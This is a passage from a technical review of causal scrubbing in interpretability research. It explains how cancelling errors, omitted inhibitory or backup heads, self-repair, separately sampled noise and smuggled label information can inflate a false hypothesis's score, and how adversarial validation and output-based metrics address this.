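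$$\frac{L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{randomized}} - L_{\text{original}}} \times 100.$$

For the parenthesis classifier, the result is less than a hundredth of a point. For the offset example with absolute error, it is 50 points, and cancellation under the false hypothesis accounts for 12.5 of them. A small result is enough to rule out serious cancellation, but a large one shows only that it is possible, so a researcher would need the individual changes in loss to find out whether it occurred.

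The post advises particular caution with models that generalize poorly. The inequality suggests that caution is needed more broadly, because the limit depends only on the size of the loss. Even a very good language model has a substantial loss on ordinary text, since much of it is unpredictable. Cancellation could therefore improve the score of a hypothesis about such a model even if the model has learned its task about as well as possible.

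### When help outweighs harm

Cancelling errors can push the loss-recovered score above 100%. Redwood Research constructed a guessing game in which a false hypothesis makes a model look much better than it is. The model receives a number and a mode, which is EASY or HARD equally often. It has to give the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't compute. In EASY mode it gains 2 points for a correct answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. In HARD mode it gains 10 or loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0 in either mode.

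The model's best strategy is to guess in EASY mode and answer "I don't know" in HARD mode. This earns an average of 0.5 points in EASY mode and 0 in HARD mode, or 0.25 overall. Under the false hypothesis, the model guesses in EASY mode but gives the correct answer in HARD mode.

For a HARD input whose correct answer is 1, the test may take the model's output from any input for which the hypothesis predicts a 1. Half of these are other HARD inputs, on which the model outputs "I don't know", and half are EASY inputs on which it guessed 1. The swap therefore gives the correct answer half of the time, which raises the average in HARD mode from 0 to 5. In EASY mode, the swap replaces half of the guesses with "I don't know", which lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.25.

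Overall, the average rises from 0.25 to 2.625. Shuffled outputs would earn −1.125, so the counterpart of loss recovered is

$$\frac{2.625 - (-1.125)}{0.25 - (-1.125)} \approx 273\%.$$

A result this far above 100% would attract attention. But in a larger hypothesis, the surplus could offset harm elsewhere and hide it by bringing the combined score close to 100%. The bound still applies, in a different form, because perfect play would earn 6 points on average, so replacements can help by at most 5.75.

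### Scores without a floor

The bound fails for some common measures, such as the logit difference, because they have no best possible value. A logit is the score a language model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the correct token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong token. Replacements can raise this difference by any amount on an input, even if the model already answers correctly.

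*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies how language models handle sentences whose opening words invite a wrong reading. Its circuits for the small model Pythia-70m scored 0.20 on one type of sentence and 3.48 on another, where 1 means that a circuit matches the full model's logit difference. A score of 3.48 doesn't itself establish cancellation, but errors that large can cancel in an average. If the full model had the same logit difference on every input, a circuit that tripled it on a third of the inputs and reduced it to zero on the rest would match the full model's average perfectly.

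High scores also occur on the two-name completion task described earlier. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports a median well above 100% for the version of the circuit that best represents its discoverers' hypothesis.

The same study found that computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher results than the discoverers' method, which was to average the logit differences over all prompts and then compute one percentage. For example, suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the discoverers' method gives a score of 100%. The separate percentages are 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. The second prompt dominates this average because the full model's difference on it is so small.

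Loss recovered can be misleading on individual samples, which complicates the advice in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* to look at it there. The score's denominator is the input's randomized loss minus its original loss. If the two losses are close, the denominator is close to zero, and a tiny change in loss can produce an enormous percentage. If the original loss is higher, the denominator is negative, and a replacement that increases the loss raises the score. The raw changes in loss have neither problem, so a researcher can compare them across inputs before dividing.

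## Scores inflated by omitted or separately sampled components

A false hypothesis can score well even without gains on some inputs offsetting losses on others. The effects of a network's components are often correlated. For example, one component may raise an output while another lowers it, or several may make the same error at once. If a hypothesis ignores such a correlation, the replacements can remove it, and the scrubbed model may then perform well enough to inflate the hypothesis's score. The change in loss on each input doesn't reliably show this inflation, and in the simplest example the change is zero on every input.

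### Leaving out components that cancel

Suppose a network adds up three components,

$$f(x) = \sin(x) + \sin(x) - \sin(x),$$

and the correct label is $\sin(x)$. Two components produce the answer and the third inhibits it. The inputs cover a full cycle of the sine evenly, the loss is squared error, and the network makes no mistakes.

A researcher now proposes that only the first component matters. The other two both feed the output, so causal scrubbing takes their activations from a single random item $x'$. They contribute $\sin(x') - \sin(x') = 0$, which leaves a scrubbed output of $\sin(x)$. This equals the original output for every input and every draw of $x'$, so cancellation between components gives the hypothesis a score of 100% even though it omits two of the three.

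| Hypothesis | Scrubbed output | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first component matters | $\sin(x)$ | 0 | 100% |
| The first and second matter | $2\sin(x) - \sin(x')$ | 1 | 0% |
| All three matter | $\sin(x)$ | 0 | 100% |

The second row scores 0% because its error is $\sin(x) - \sin(x')$, the same as with shuffled outputs. A researcher who started with the first hypothesis and correctly added the second component would see the score fall to 0% and might conclude that the addition was a mistake.

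The false hypothesis passes only because both omitted components use the same item. With a separate item for each, the output would be $\sin(x) + \sin(x') - \sin(x'')$, giving a loss of 1 and a score of 0%. Zero ablation and mean ablation wouldn't expose the false hypothesis, because a sine averages zero over a full cycle and both methods would output $\sin(x)$.

### Inhibition in GPT-2 small

Trained networks also contain components that oppose each other. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small performs the two-name completion task mentioned earlier. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John hands someone a drink, and the model has to name the recipient. The correct answer is Mary, the name that isn't repeated. The paper's circuit has 26 attention heads. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, are name mover heads, which raise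 the score of the name they attend to, in this case Mary.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, called negative name mover heads, also attend to names, but they lower the scores of the names they attend to. To check this, the team calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a name, and reversed the sign. The name was then among the five highest-scoring tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. In the intact model, replacing either head's direct contribution with its value on a sentence with other names increases Mary's lead over John.

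Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads make the model less confident so that its loss is smaller when it is wrong. GPT-2 small is rarely wrong on this dataset, giving the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. But the correct name's average probability is only 49%, which implies an average loss of at least $-\ln 0.49 \approx 0.71$. Leaving out the negative heads can therefore lower the loss considerably, though it might raise the loss on text where the name movers are often wrong.

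One omission can hide another. In an invented example, three name movers each add 2 to Mary's lead and two negative heads each subtract 1, for a total of 4. A hypothesis that leaves out both negative heads gives a lead of 6, or 150% of the original. If it also leaves out one name mover, the lead returns to 4, and the hypothesis matches the model on every sentence while omitting three of the five heads.

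This is why Wang and colleagues test circuits for completeness as well as faithfulness. A faithful circuit performs the task as well as the whole model, and a complete circuit contains all the nodes the model uses for the task. They describe a simpler circuit that is faithful but less complete than their own, which also fails the hardest completeness tests.

An explanation can match a model's behaviour with the wrong mechanism even without cancelling errors. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines cross-layer transcoders, which researchers use to trace circuits. In a toy model of logical operations whose workings are known, a transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step computations. This sum gives the right behaviour but hides the intermediate steps.

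### Self-repair and backup heads

Ablating a component can also change what later components do. When those changes offset part of the ablation's effect, researchers call this self-repair. In the name task, it comes partly from backup name mover heads, which contribute little until the regular name movers are disabled.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backup heads mask the name movers' contribution. Removing all three name movers changed the correct name's lead by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Judged by this result alone, the name movers account for about 11% of the lead. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

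The backups are just as easy to miss. Gong and colleagues prove that any score that uses only a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method therefore ablates each head once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Adding the heads it found to the circuit cut a measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

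The method also depends on removing the right heads. The team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 whose removal did the most similar damage to removing the name movers. Removing these sets instead did not reveal the backups. This limits Redwood Research's advice to run pairs of experiments that differ only in whether they scrub one component. Such a pair will show little or no difference for a dormant backup unless both experiments also disable the heads it backs up.

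Self-repair also occurs outside this task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, resample-ablated individual attention heads on general text in several model families. They compared each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the change in that logit after ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

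Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the sum of the components' outputs according to its size. Removing a head usually makes this sum smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it, and LayerNorm amplifies the rest by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30% of self-repair.

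#### Is self-repair a response to damage?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is mostly the release of inhibition that was already there. On their true-or-false task, they varied the signal in the one or two neurons that matter most to the answer, and measured how the contribution of each later component $r$ changed:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the signal's position on the scale from +1 to −1, and $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on $\lambda$. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component opposes the signal, and weakening the signal weakens that opposition. Someone who only compares the model before and after ablation sees a component that seems to compensate for the ablation.

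The signal could reach 81 later components in four models. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. The sample overrepresents components whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold for the whole network. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fit the formula, and all seven opposed the signal.

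This account would make omitted inhibition and self-repair two effects of the same components, but it probably doesn't cover every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one at a time, from the language model Pythia-410M. As more were removed, the heads that normally suppress copying nearly stopped doing so, which fits the account. The backup heads also responded more strongly. When the study cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, the suppression heads still changed as expected but the backup heads didn't compensate, so at least some backup heads respond to something other than the loss of direct input. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that are inactive until an ablation switches them on.

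It is also uncertain how much inhibition language models contain. Ahmad and colleagues cite a finding from *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) that, across 18 models, contributions against the predicted token are typically seven times as large as those in favour. But *Through the Looking Glass* also found that the negative contributions to a token looked no different from those to a control token, so much of what they reflect may be background activity rather than suppression of a particular prediction.

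#### When self-repair affects causal scrubbing

Whether self-repair can raise a causal scrubbing score depends on what the hypothesis includes. If the hypothesis excludes a backup head as irrelevant, the head's activation comes from an ordinary run on another input. The name movers are intact in that run, so the backup stays dormant. If the hypothesis includes the backup in an important node, such as one that groups all the later layers, the test recomputes that node from the scrubbed activations, and the backup can compensate. The final LayerNorm is usually part of the output node, so it can compensate under almost any hypothesis.

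### Sampling correlated noise separately

A hypothesis can also gain from how the test samples the parts it doesn't explain. Let $U$ and $V$ be two noise terms that the network adds to its output. The variance of their sum is

$$\operatorname{Var}(U + V) = \operatorname{Var}(U) + \operatorname{Var}(V) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(U, V).$$

If the test draws $U$ from one input and $V$ from another, their covariance becomes zero. This reduces the total noise when the terms usually err in the same direction. For two terms with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their sum falls from $2\sigma^2(1 + \rho)$ to $2\sigma^2$, so it halves if they are perfectly correlated.

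Redwood Research illustrates this with a model that has to represent two independent variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in one neuron. The task is to output a weighted sum of their squares. The model squares a combination of the two,

$$(cx_1 + dx_2)^2 = c^2x_1^2 + d^2x_2^2 + 2cd\,x_1x_2,$$

and the last term is interference that the task doesn't call for. A reasonable hypothesis explains the two squares and treats the interference as noise. Causal scrubbing then takes the interference from a random input, which leaves the average loss about the same.

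But a researcher may redraw the graph in any way that preserves the output, for example by writing the interference as $cd\,x_1x_2 + cd\,x_1x_2$. If both variables have mean 0 and variance 1, and the hypothesis lets the test sample the halves separately, the variance of the interference drops from $4c^2d^2$ to $2c^2d^2$. Splitting it into $k$ equal, separately sampled parts would reduce the variance to $4c^2d^2/k$, which is close to 0 when $k$ is large.

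To see the effect on the score, let $c = d = 1$, let the label be $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, and suppose the label has a variance of 10. The interference is then the model's only error. The original loss is 4, the randomized loss is $10 + 10 + 4 = 24$, and sampling the two halves separately lowers the loss to 2:

$$\frac{24 - 2}{24 - 4} = 110\%.$$

This surplus could hide a mistake elsewhere in the hypothesis. If the hypothesis also left out something, and that omission raised the loss by 2, the score would be exactly 100%.

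When the correlation is negative, sampling separately increases the noise, as it does for the two omitted sine components. Either sampling rule can inflate the score for some hypotheses, because sampling together preserves cancellation between omitted components and sampling separately removes errors that they share.

### Experiments 3a, 3c and 3d

The same problem appeared in Redwood Research's work on the parenthesis classifier. Head 2.1, which is supposed to carry out the horizon test, gathers evidence from every position in the string and should signal "unbalanced" if there is evidence of failure at even one position.

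Experiment 3a takes the head's input at each position from a different string. The replacement must give the same result on the horizon test at that position and meet some conditions on length and the end of the string. This hypothesis recovered 77% of the loss. The average loss on balanced strings was 3.61. These strings make up 26% of the data, so they account for about 0.94 of the total loss of 0.97.

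The cause was a slight mismatch between the horizon test and what the network computes. Some strings pass the test at a given position but still carry a signal there that suggests imbalance. Each run makes up to 40 replacements, so it often includes at least one of these strings, and the head then classifies a balanced string as unbalanced.

The next two hypotheses are more specific about where the information at each position comes from. Experiment 3d tests the hypothesis that only the combined output of attention layer 0 and the first two multilayer perceptrons matters, so it takes everything else from a random string. Experiment 3c also samples these three components separately.

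| Experiment | Strings sampled for each position | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 1 | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| 3d | 2 | 0.81 | 81% | 87% |
| 3c | 4 | 0.69 | 84% | 87% |

A more specific hypothesis would normally score lower, but here the score rose with each step. The losses for 3a and 3c differ by 0.28, more than three times the standard error of that difference if the runs are independent, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

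Redwood Research concluded that the extra sampling diluted the misleading signal. The parts of the input at a position can all suggest imbalance together when they come from one string, but when they come from different strings, a part with a misleading signal usually appears alongside parts without one.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the misleading signal at each position follows a standard normal distribution, and the head reports a failure whenever the signal exceeds 2 at any of 40 positions. It would then report a false failure in about 60% of runs. If the signal consists of two identical halves and the test samples them separately, its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.71, and false failures occur in about 9% of runs. With four identical parts, they occur in about 0.1%. The real improvement was much smaller, presumably because the parts don't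 carry identical signals.

Redwood Research rejected the higher scores as unjustified. If the parts can be sampled from different strings that pass the test at a position, then taking them all from one such string should also be acceptable, and this did more damage in experiment 3a.

Experiment 3b also scored 84%, but by correcting the feature. Head 0.0 puts some attention on parentheses before the current position as well as after it, and 3b adjusts the horizon test to reflect this. The adjustment makes 3b a more accurate description of the network than 3a. Experiment 3c got the same score as 3b without being more accurate than 3a.

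Cancellation across inputs can't explain the improvement in 3c, because the classifier's original loss is so small that scrubbing could barely lower it. Separate sampling instead reduced the damage from the hypothesis's own replacements. A low original loss rules out large hidden gains over the original model, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between hypotheses.

### Smuggled information

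In both previous cases, the replacements removed an inhibiting effect or a shared error. Replacements can also give the model information it never had. This happens in Redwood Research's guessing game, where a false hypothesis raised the average reward from 0.25 to 2.625.

The original model can't compute the hash, so its outputs carry no information about the correct answer in either mode. But the researcher's interpretation graph includes the correct answer for HARD inputs, and the test uses this graph to choose replacements, which passes the answer to the scrubbed model. On HARD inputs, the scrubbed model's output reveals the answer half the time and is otherwise "I don't know", so it carries half a bit of information about the answer.

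The same thing can happen whenever an interpretation computes something that the network can't. A researcher who has the correct labels can easily write such an interpretation, especially for a task the network does poorly.

### Adversarial validation

Redwood Research proposed catching these cases with an adversary, an idea it credits largely to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The adversary tries to find details that, when added to the hypothesis, considerably change the predicted performance. If the original hypothesis captured everything relevant, no addition should make much difference.

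Redwood Research combines two hypotheses with an operation it calls a join. The join of $h_1$ and $h_2$ permits a swap only if both hypotheses permit it. Each node of the joined interpretation carries a pair of features, one from each hypothesis, and two inputs are interchangeable there only if they have the same values for both features. For example, if $h_1$ is that a node detects whether a number exceeds 3 and $h_2$ is that it detects whether the number is even, the join allows 5 to replace 7 but not 8.

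In experiment 3c, the adversary can require all the parts at a position to come from the same string. The original hypothesis permits this choice, which turns the experiment into 3a and lowers the score from 84% to 77%. The table applies the same method to the other examples. All scores except those for 3c and 3a are calculated here from the set-ups above.

| Hypothesis | What the adversary adds | Score before | Score after |
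|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first sine component matters | The second component matters too | 100% | 0% |
| Split interference that hides a mistake | Both halves must come from the same input | 100% | 90% |
| Experiment 3c | All parts at a position must come from the same string | 84% | 77% |
| Hash game | The mode matters too | 273% | 100% |

In the hash game, once the mode is added, HARD inputs can be swapped only with other HARD inputs, and the model always answers "I don't know" on these. The average reward returns to 0.25. This large change reveals the flaw in the hypothesis, even though the new score is 100%.

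The worst-case test described earlier is closely related. Buck Shlegeris suggested it in a comment under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* and considered it equivalent to letting an adversary choose a second hypothesis and scoring the join of the two hypotheses. The result can never exceed 100%, because the adversary can always choose a hypothesis that permits no swaps, which restores the original model.

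In the hash game, an adversary that looks only for the worst score fails to expose the false hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, every way of mixing HARD and EASY inputs raises the average reward, so the adversary gets the lowest score from a join by keeping them apart. The hypothesis then scores 100% and passes. To notice the problem, a researcher has to look for a large change between the scores before and after the join.

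Another reply under the post points out that using one fixed replacement for all equivalent inputs can lower the score more than any join. In the hash game, the worst choice is a HARD input, which makes the model answer "I don't know" every time. The average reward falls to 0 and the score to about 82%.

### Problems that remain unsolved

Redwood Research did not know how to combine two hypotheses that redraw the network's graph in incompatible ways. Suppose one graph computes a sum as $(x_0 + x_1) + x_2$ and the other as $x_0 + (x_1 + x_2)$. Both are correct, but the first has no node for $x_1 + x_2$ and the second has none for $x_0 + x_1$, so there is no obvious way to require agreement on both partial sums. Larger graphs can differ much more. The team considered this a serious gap because useful hypotheses often depend on redrawing the graph. It reported in 2022 that ARC had worked on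 essentially the same problem without solving it.

Searching for damaging additions also takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the name circuit uses 26 of them. An adversary that only chooses which of the other 118 heads to leave intact has $2^{118}$ options, or about $3 \times 10^{35}$. Redwood Research suspected that rejecting every false explanation is computationally intractable in general. A practical adversary will therefore miss some flaws, and a hypothesis may survive only because the search was too weak.

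A worst-case score also makes it harder to improve a hypothesis step by step. A co-author of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* expected it to be less smooth than an average, because a small correction might leave the score unchanged if the same flaw still determines the worst case. Redwood Research also had no settled way to reward specific explanations, and expected that such a contest would by default produce explanations that people could not understand.

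### Adversarial ablation of weight-sparse circuits

A 2026 discussion of weight-sparse circuits led to a more limited version of the adversary. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains models in which most weights are zero, then prunes nodes until only a small circuit for a given task remains. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reproduced the main results on small models trained on simple stories, but found that pruning can produce circuits that don't reflect how the model works.

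In one test, the original task was to continue a phrase such as "when leo ran to the beach" with the right pronoun. The researcher changed the correct next word to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this nonsense task right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that responded to male names in the original model but to female names in the pruned circuit.

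Pruned circuits sometimes failed on sentences that the original model got right. In a task with two names, the researcher pruned only on sentences in which the names had opposite genders. A circuit could then do well by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second name, without using the first. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, although the original model got 81% of those sentences right.

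LayerNorm contributed to the low losses. Pruning shrinks the total that enters the final LayerNorm, which then amplifies the few contributions that remain. When the researcher fixed the scaling at its value in the original model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. The researcher suggests that future work needs a better measure of faithfulness, and that causal scrubbing is on the right track but possibly too strict.

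A commenter under *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reported similar problems in other work and attributed them to cancellation between components. The commenter argued that in a very large graph, a pruning method can reach almost any result with very few nodes by removing important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. The usual test preserves this cancellation because it removes all the nodes outside the circuit at once.

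The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of these nodes to remove and which to leave intact, to maximize the loss. If the circuit is right, leaving an outside node intact shouldn't hurt performance. In the sine example with zero ablation, removing both omitted components gives the correct output, but removing only the third gives $2\sin(x)$, which has a loss of 0.5 and a score of 50%. Leaving a node intact has the same effect as joining the hypothesis with one in which the node matters, so this is a restricted form of adversarial validation. It doesn't require combining incompatible graphs, because every choice uses the same set of nodes.

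The adversary gives each outside node an adjustable degree of removal and uses gradients to find settings that increase the loss, rather than trying every subset. According to the commenter, this also makes it unnecessary to fix the LayerNorm scaling.

An adversary with too much freedom could make even a faithful circuit fail by finding settings that exploit random noise on a particular input. The commenter's group therefore requires the adversary to use the same settings for a whole batch of inputs, so it can exploit regular patterns in the omitted nodes but not noise specific to one input.

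## Whether an explanation must match each output or only the average loss

Errors on different inputs can cancel because causal scrubbing compares two average losses. A test could instead compare the scrubbed model's output with the original model's on every input, so that any difference counted against the hypothesis. Redwood Research considered this test but rejected it. Readers disputed the decision in comments under the method's appendix and under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, where one commenter noted that how the appendix treated the question was controversial even among its authors.

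### The argument for comparing averages

The argument has three steps:

1. The thing to be explained is an expected value, such as a model's average loss on a dataset.
2. Whatever leaves this value unchanged needs no explanation.
3. It is therefore enough to compare the averages before and after scrubbing.

In support of the first step, Redwood Research points out that a lot of interpretability work fits this form. For example, Nanda and Lieberum's analysis of a network that does modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) explains why the network's average loss on validation data is low. A commenter under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* added that someone who understands why a model does well on validation data may be able to predict whether it will do well on new data, and that a test for this purpose shouldn't require an explanation of anything else.

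Two cases support the second step. One is a randomly initialized network, whose outputs are an arbitrary function of its inputs. Accounting for each output would mean describing all the random weights, although the network does nothing interesting. Its average loss has a much shorter explanation, which is that the outputs have nothing to do with the labels. (Only the raw losses can support this explanation, because the loss-recovered score is close to 0/0, as in the XOR example.)

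The other case is interference, as in the earlier example of one neuron that represents two variables. Scrubbing moves the interference errors to different inputs. In that example, the loss stays at 4, while the mean squared distance between the old and new outputs is 8. Redwood Research accepts this result only if the interference is unstructured. If another part of the model compensates for the interference, the hypothesis must include that part.

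The third step is the weakest because false hypotheses can also leave the average loss unchanged. For this reason, one of causal scrubbing's developers, in a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, regretted that the original write-up had presented the method as a test of hypotheses rather than as a way to compute one of the predictions a hypothesis makes.

Even matching the loss on every input isn't enough to establish a hypothesis. Redwood Research acknowledges that if a model never makes an error, a researcher can replace the entire graph, including the loss calculation, with one that always returns 0. This replacement matches the loss on every input without explaining anything about how the model works.

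### A model with harmless noise

Suppose a model outputs the correct label plus noise,

$$\hat{y} = y + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of everything else. The hypothesis is that the model computes the label and that the noise is irrelevant. Scrubbing therefore keeps $y$ and replaces $\varepsilon$ with a fresh draw $\varepsilon'$. The squared loss is 1 before and after, but the outputs move:

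$$E[(\varepsilon' - \varepsilon)^2] = 1 + 1 = 2.$$

If the labels have a variance of 10, the randomized loss is $2 \times 10 + 1 = 21$, and the hypothesis recovers $(21 - 1)/(21 - 1) = 100\%$ of the loss. We can also score the hypothesis by output distance, with 100% for identical outputs and 0% for shuffled ones. Shuffling moves the outputs by a mean squared distance of $2 \times 11 = 22$, so the hypothesis scores $1 - 2/22 \approx 91\%$. It loses 9 points because it does not reproduce the noise, which we did not want to explain.

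Part of this distance comes from the replacement noise. If scrubbing set the noise to 0 instead, the outputs would move by only 1. Li and Janson make the related point that if two replacements both remove all information about the input and one hurts performance more, the extra damage can't be due entirely to the removal. But setting the noise to 0 lowers the loss from 1 to 0, which raises the loss-recovered score to 105%. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to preserve the average loss with fresh noise or keep the outputs closer with a constant.

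### Sine and cosine

In *All of eca's Comments + Replies*, eca, a reader of the appendix, argued that the function a model computes can change greatly without changing the loss. In eca's example, a network has learned $\sin(x)$ from data that almost always follows that curve. A researcher evaluates it on an unusual subset where every label is 0 and finds a hypothesis that recovers all of the loss, but a plot of the scrubbed outputs looks like $\cos(x)$. The two functions have the same squared loss because $\sin^2(x)$ and $\cos^2(x)$ both average 0.5 over a full cycle, yet the mean squared distance between them is 1.

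LawrenceC, replying for the team, said that the researcher may choose a different quantity to explain. If the goal is to explain why the network computes a sine, the quantity should be $|\sin(x) - \text{model}(x)|$. This is 0 for the original network and averages about 0.90 for a cosine, so the hypothesis would fail. If the quantity is the squared distance from the labels, the researcher is asking why the network's loss is as high as it is, and a cosine's loss is equally high.

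eca replied that a researcher who studies an opaque network doesn't know that it computes a sine, and so can't write down this quantity. The researcher does have the original outputs, however, and can measure how far the scrubbed outputs are from them. LawrenceC's answer already permits this, because causal scrubbing draws no line between the model and the metric. The original outputs can simply take the place of the labels. The disagreement is therefore about which quantity researchers should choose, and the method works with either.

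The loss-recovered score in this example is 0/0, because shuffling the outputs doesn't change the mean loss when every label is 0. To fix this, let the labels on the odd subset be $\sin(x) + \cos(x)$, and let the hypothesis be that the network computes exactly this sum. The test may then swap $x$ with $\pi/2 - x$, which has the same label, so the scrubbed output is $\sin(x)$ or $\cos(x)$ with equal probability. The mean loss is 0.5 with or without scrubbing and the randomized loss is 1.5, so the score is 100%, even though the mean squared distance between the original and scrubbed outputs is 0.5.

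The network's output on this subset has the same structure as in the noise example:

$$\sin(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sin(x) + \cos(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sin(x) - \cos(x)\big).$$

The first term is half the label, and the second is uncorrelated with the label. If the goal is to explain only the average loss on this subset, the second term is noise, even though it is a regular function of the input. The same term is essential on the ordinary data, where the labels are $\sin(x)$, the original loss is 0 and the randomized loss is 1. Scrubbing with the same hypothesis on that data gives a loss of 0.5, so the score is 50%.

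eca also suggested that loss and output distance agree as the original loss approaches zero. For squared error, this follows from a short calculation. Let $e$ be the original error on an input and $m$ the amount by which scrubbing moves the output. The change in loss is

$$(e + m)^2 - e^2 = m^2 + 2em.$$

If the average loss stays the same, the average of $m^2$ must equal $-2$ times the average of $em$, so the outputs can move only if the movements tend to correct existing errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean squared movement is at most four times the original loss. It reaches this limit when scrubbing moves every output to the opposite side of its label, at the same distance. The outputs of a nearly perfect model therefore can't move much without changing the average loss, and the choice between the two measures matters mostly for models that make substantial errors.

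### Mechanisms that matter on other data

The longest exchange in the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* was about a heuristic that fires on some inputs without affecting a model's average performance. The commenter who defended using averages saw the heuristic as another source of noise, which an explanation often doesn't need to capture.

A critic answered that such a heuristic could be crucial on a different dataset. Leftover memorization might also do no net harm on the data the researcher studies but ruin the model's performance elsewhere. The critic expected this to be fairly common, because a general solution may contain many checks for exceptions that hardly ever affect the result on a narrow dataset. A researcher who discards everything without a net effect on the loss would miss these checks and might wrongly conclude that the model has learned a narrow trick.

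The objection starts from the same goal as the defence, predicting performance on new data. It therefore challenges the second step of the argument, because a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset can determine the result on another, as in the repaired sine example.

The critic also rejected the idea that scrubbing should ignore a mechanism because its effects look random. If a hypothesis says that the network uses only the sign of some activation and not its size, doubling the activation should leave every output unchanged. If the outputs change, the size matters to the computation, even if the average loss does not change. If a researcher claims that a combination of neurons computes $f$ when it really computes $f$ plus some multiple of $g$, the critic wanted the metric to reflect the mistake. Otherwise researchers could propose false mechanisms and dismiss the discrepancies as small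 random fluctuations.

The strength of this objection depends on the hypothesis. The claim that a component doesn't affect the output implies that the outputs won't change, while the weaker claim that its variation doesn't matter to the average loss implies only that the average won't change. In the noise example, the stronger claim is false and the weaker one is true, so a researcher who tests only the weaker claim shouldn't report the stronger one.

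Requiring an explanation to match every output would still not detect mechanisms that are inactive on the dataset. If a check for exceptions never triggers there, scrubbing it changes neither the loss nor the outputs. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* makes the same point about mechanisms that behave identically on a test set but differently elsewhere, and concludes that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

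### Telling noise from a false hypothesis

In the earlier offset example, the false hypothesis that an array's last entry is irrelevant leaves the average absolute error unchanged at 2. Scrubbing moves the output by −2 on a quarter of the draws and by +2 on another quarter, so the mean squared output distance is $(4 + 4)/4 = 2$. The noise example has the same distance and no change in average loss, so a researcher can't tell from these two measures which hypothesis leaves out something important.

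One source of evidence is whether the omitted part covaries with the label. The noise is independent of the label, but the last entry is one of the numbers the model has to add, so its covariance with the label is 1. Researchers can measure this covariance because they have the activations. A covariance of zero isn't conclusive, because the omitted term in the repaired sine example has no covariance with the labels on the odd subset, yet the network depends on it outside that subset.

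The two examples also differ in whether scrubbing changes the spread of the losses. In the noise example, fresh noise has the same distribution as the old noise, so the scrubbed losses have the same distribution as the original ones. In the offset example, the absolute error is always 2 before scrubbing and can be 0, 2 or 4 afterwards.

Redwood Research preferred averages partly because, it argued, comparing the full distribution of a model's behaviour would require an explanation of its noise. This is true if the comparison pairs outputs input by input, but not if it compares the overall distribution of losses before and after scrubbing. That comparison doesn't penalize fresh noise, and it still exposes the false hypothesis in the offset example. It fails in the sine example, where scrubbing doesn't change the distribution of losses.

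Testing on new data is a stronger check. In the offset example, if the last entry is −5 or +5 instead of −1 or +1, the original error is still 2, but the scrubbed errors are 2, 2, 8 and 12 with equal probability, which average 6. The noise example would pass the same kind of test as long as the noise stayed independent of the label and kept its variance. A real network usually gives the same output each time it runs on an input, so its "noise" is some function of the input. Calling it noise means claiming that this function won't matter on the data the researcher cares about, and testing on several datasets is the most direct way to check that claim.

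### How the proposed replacements compare

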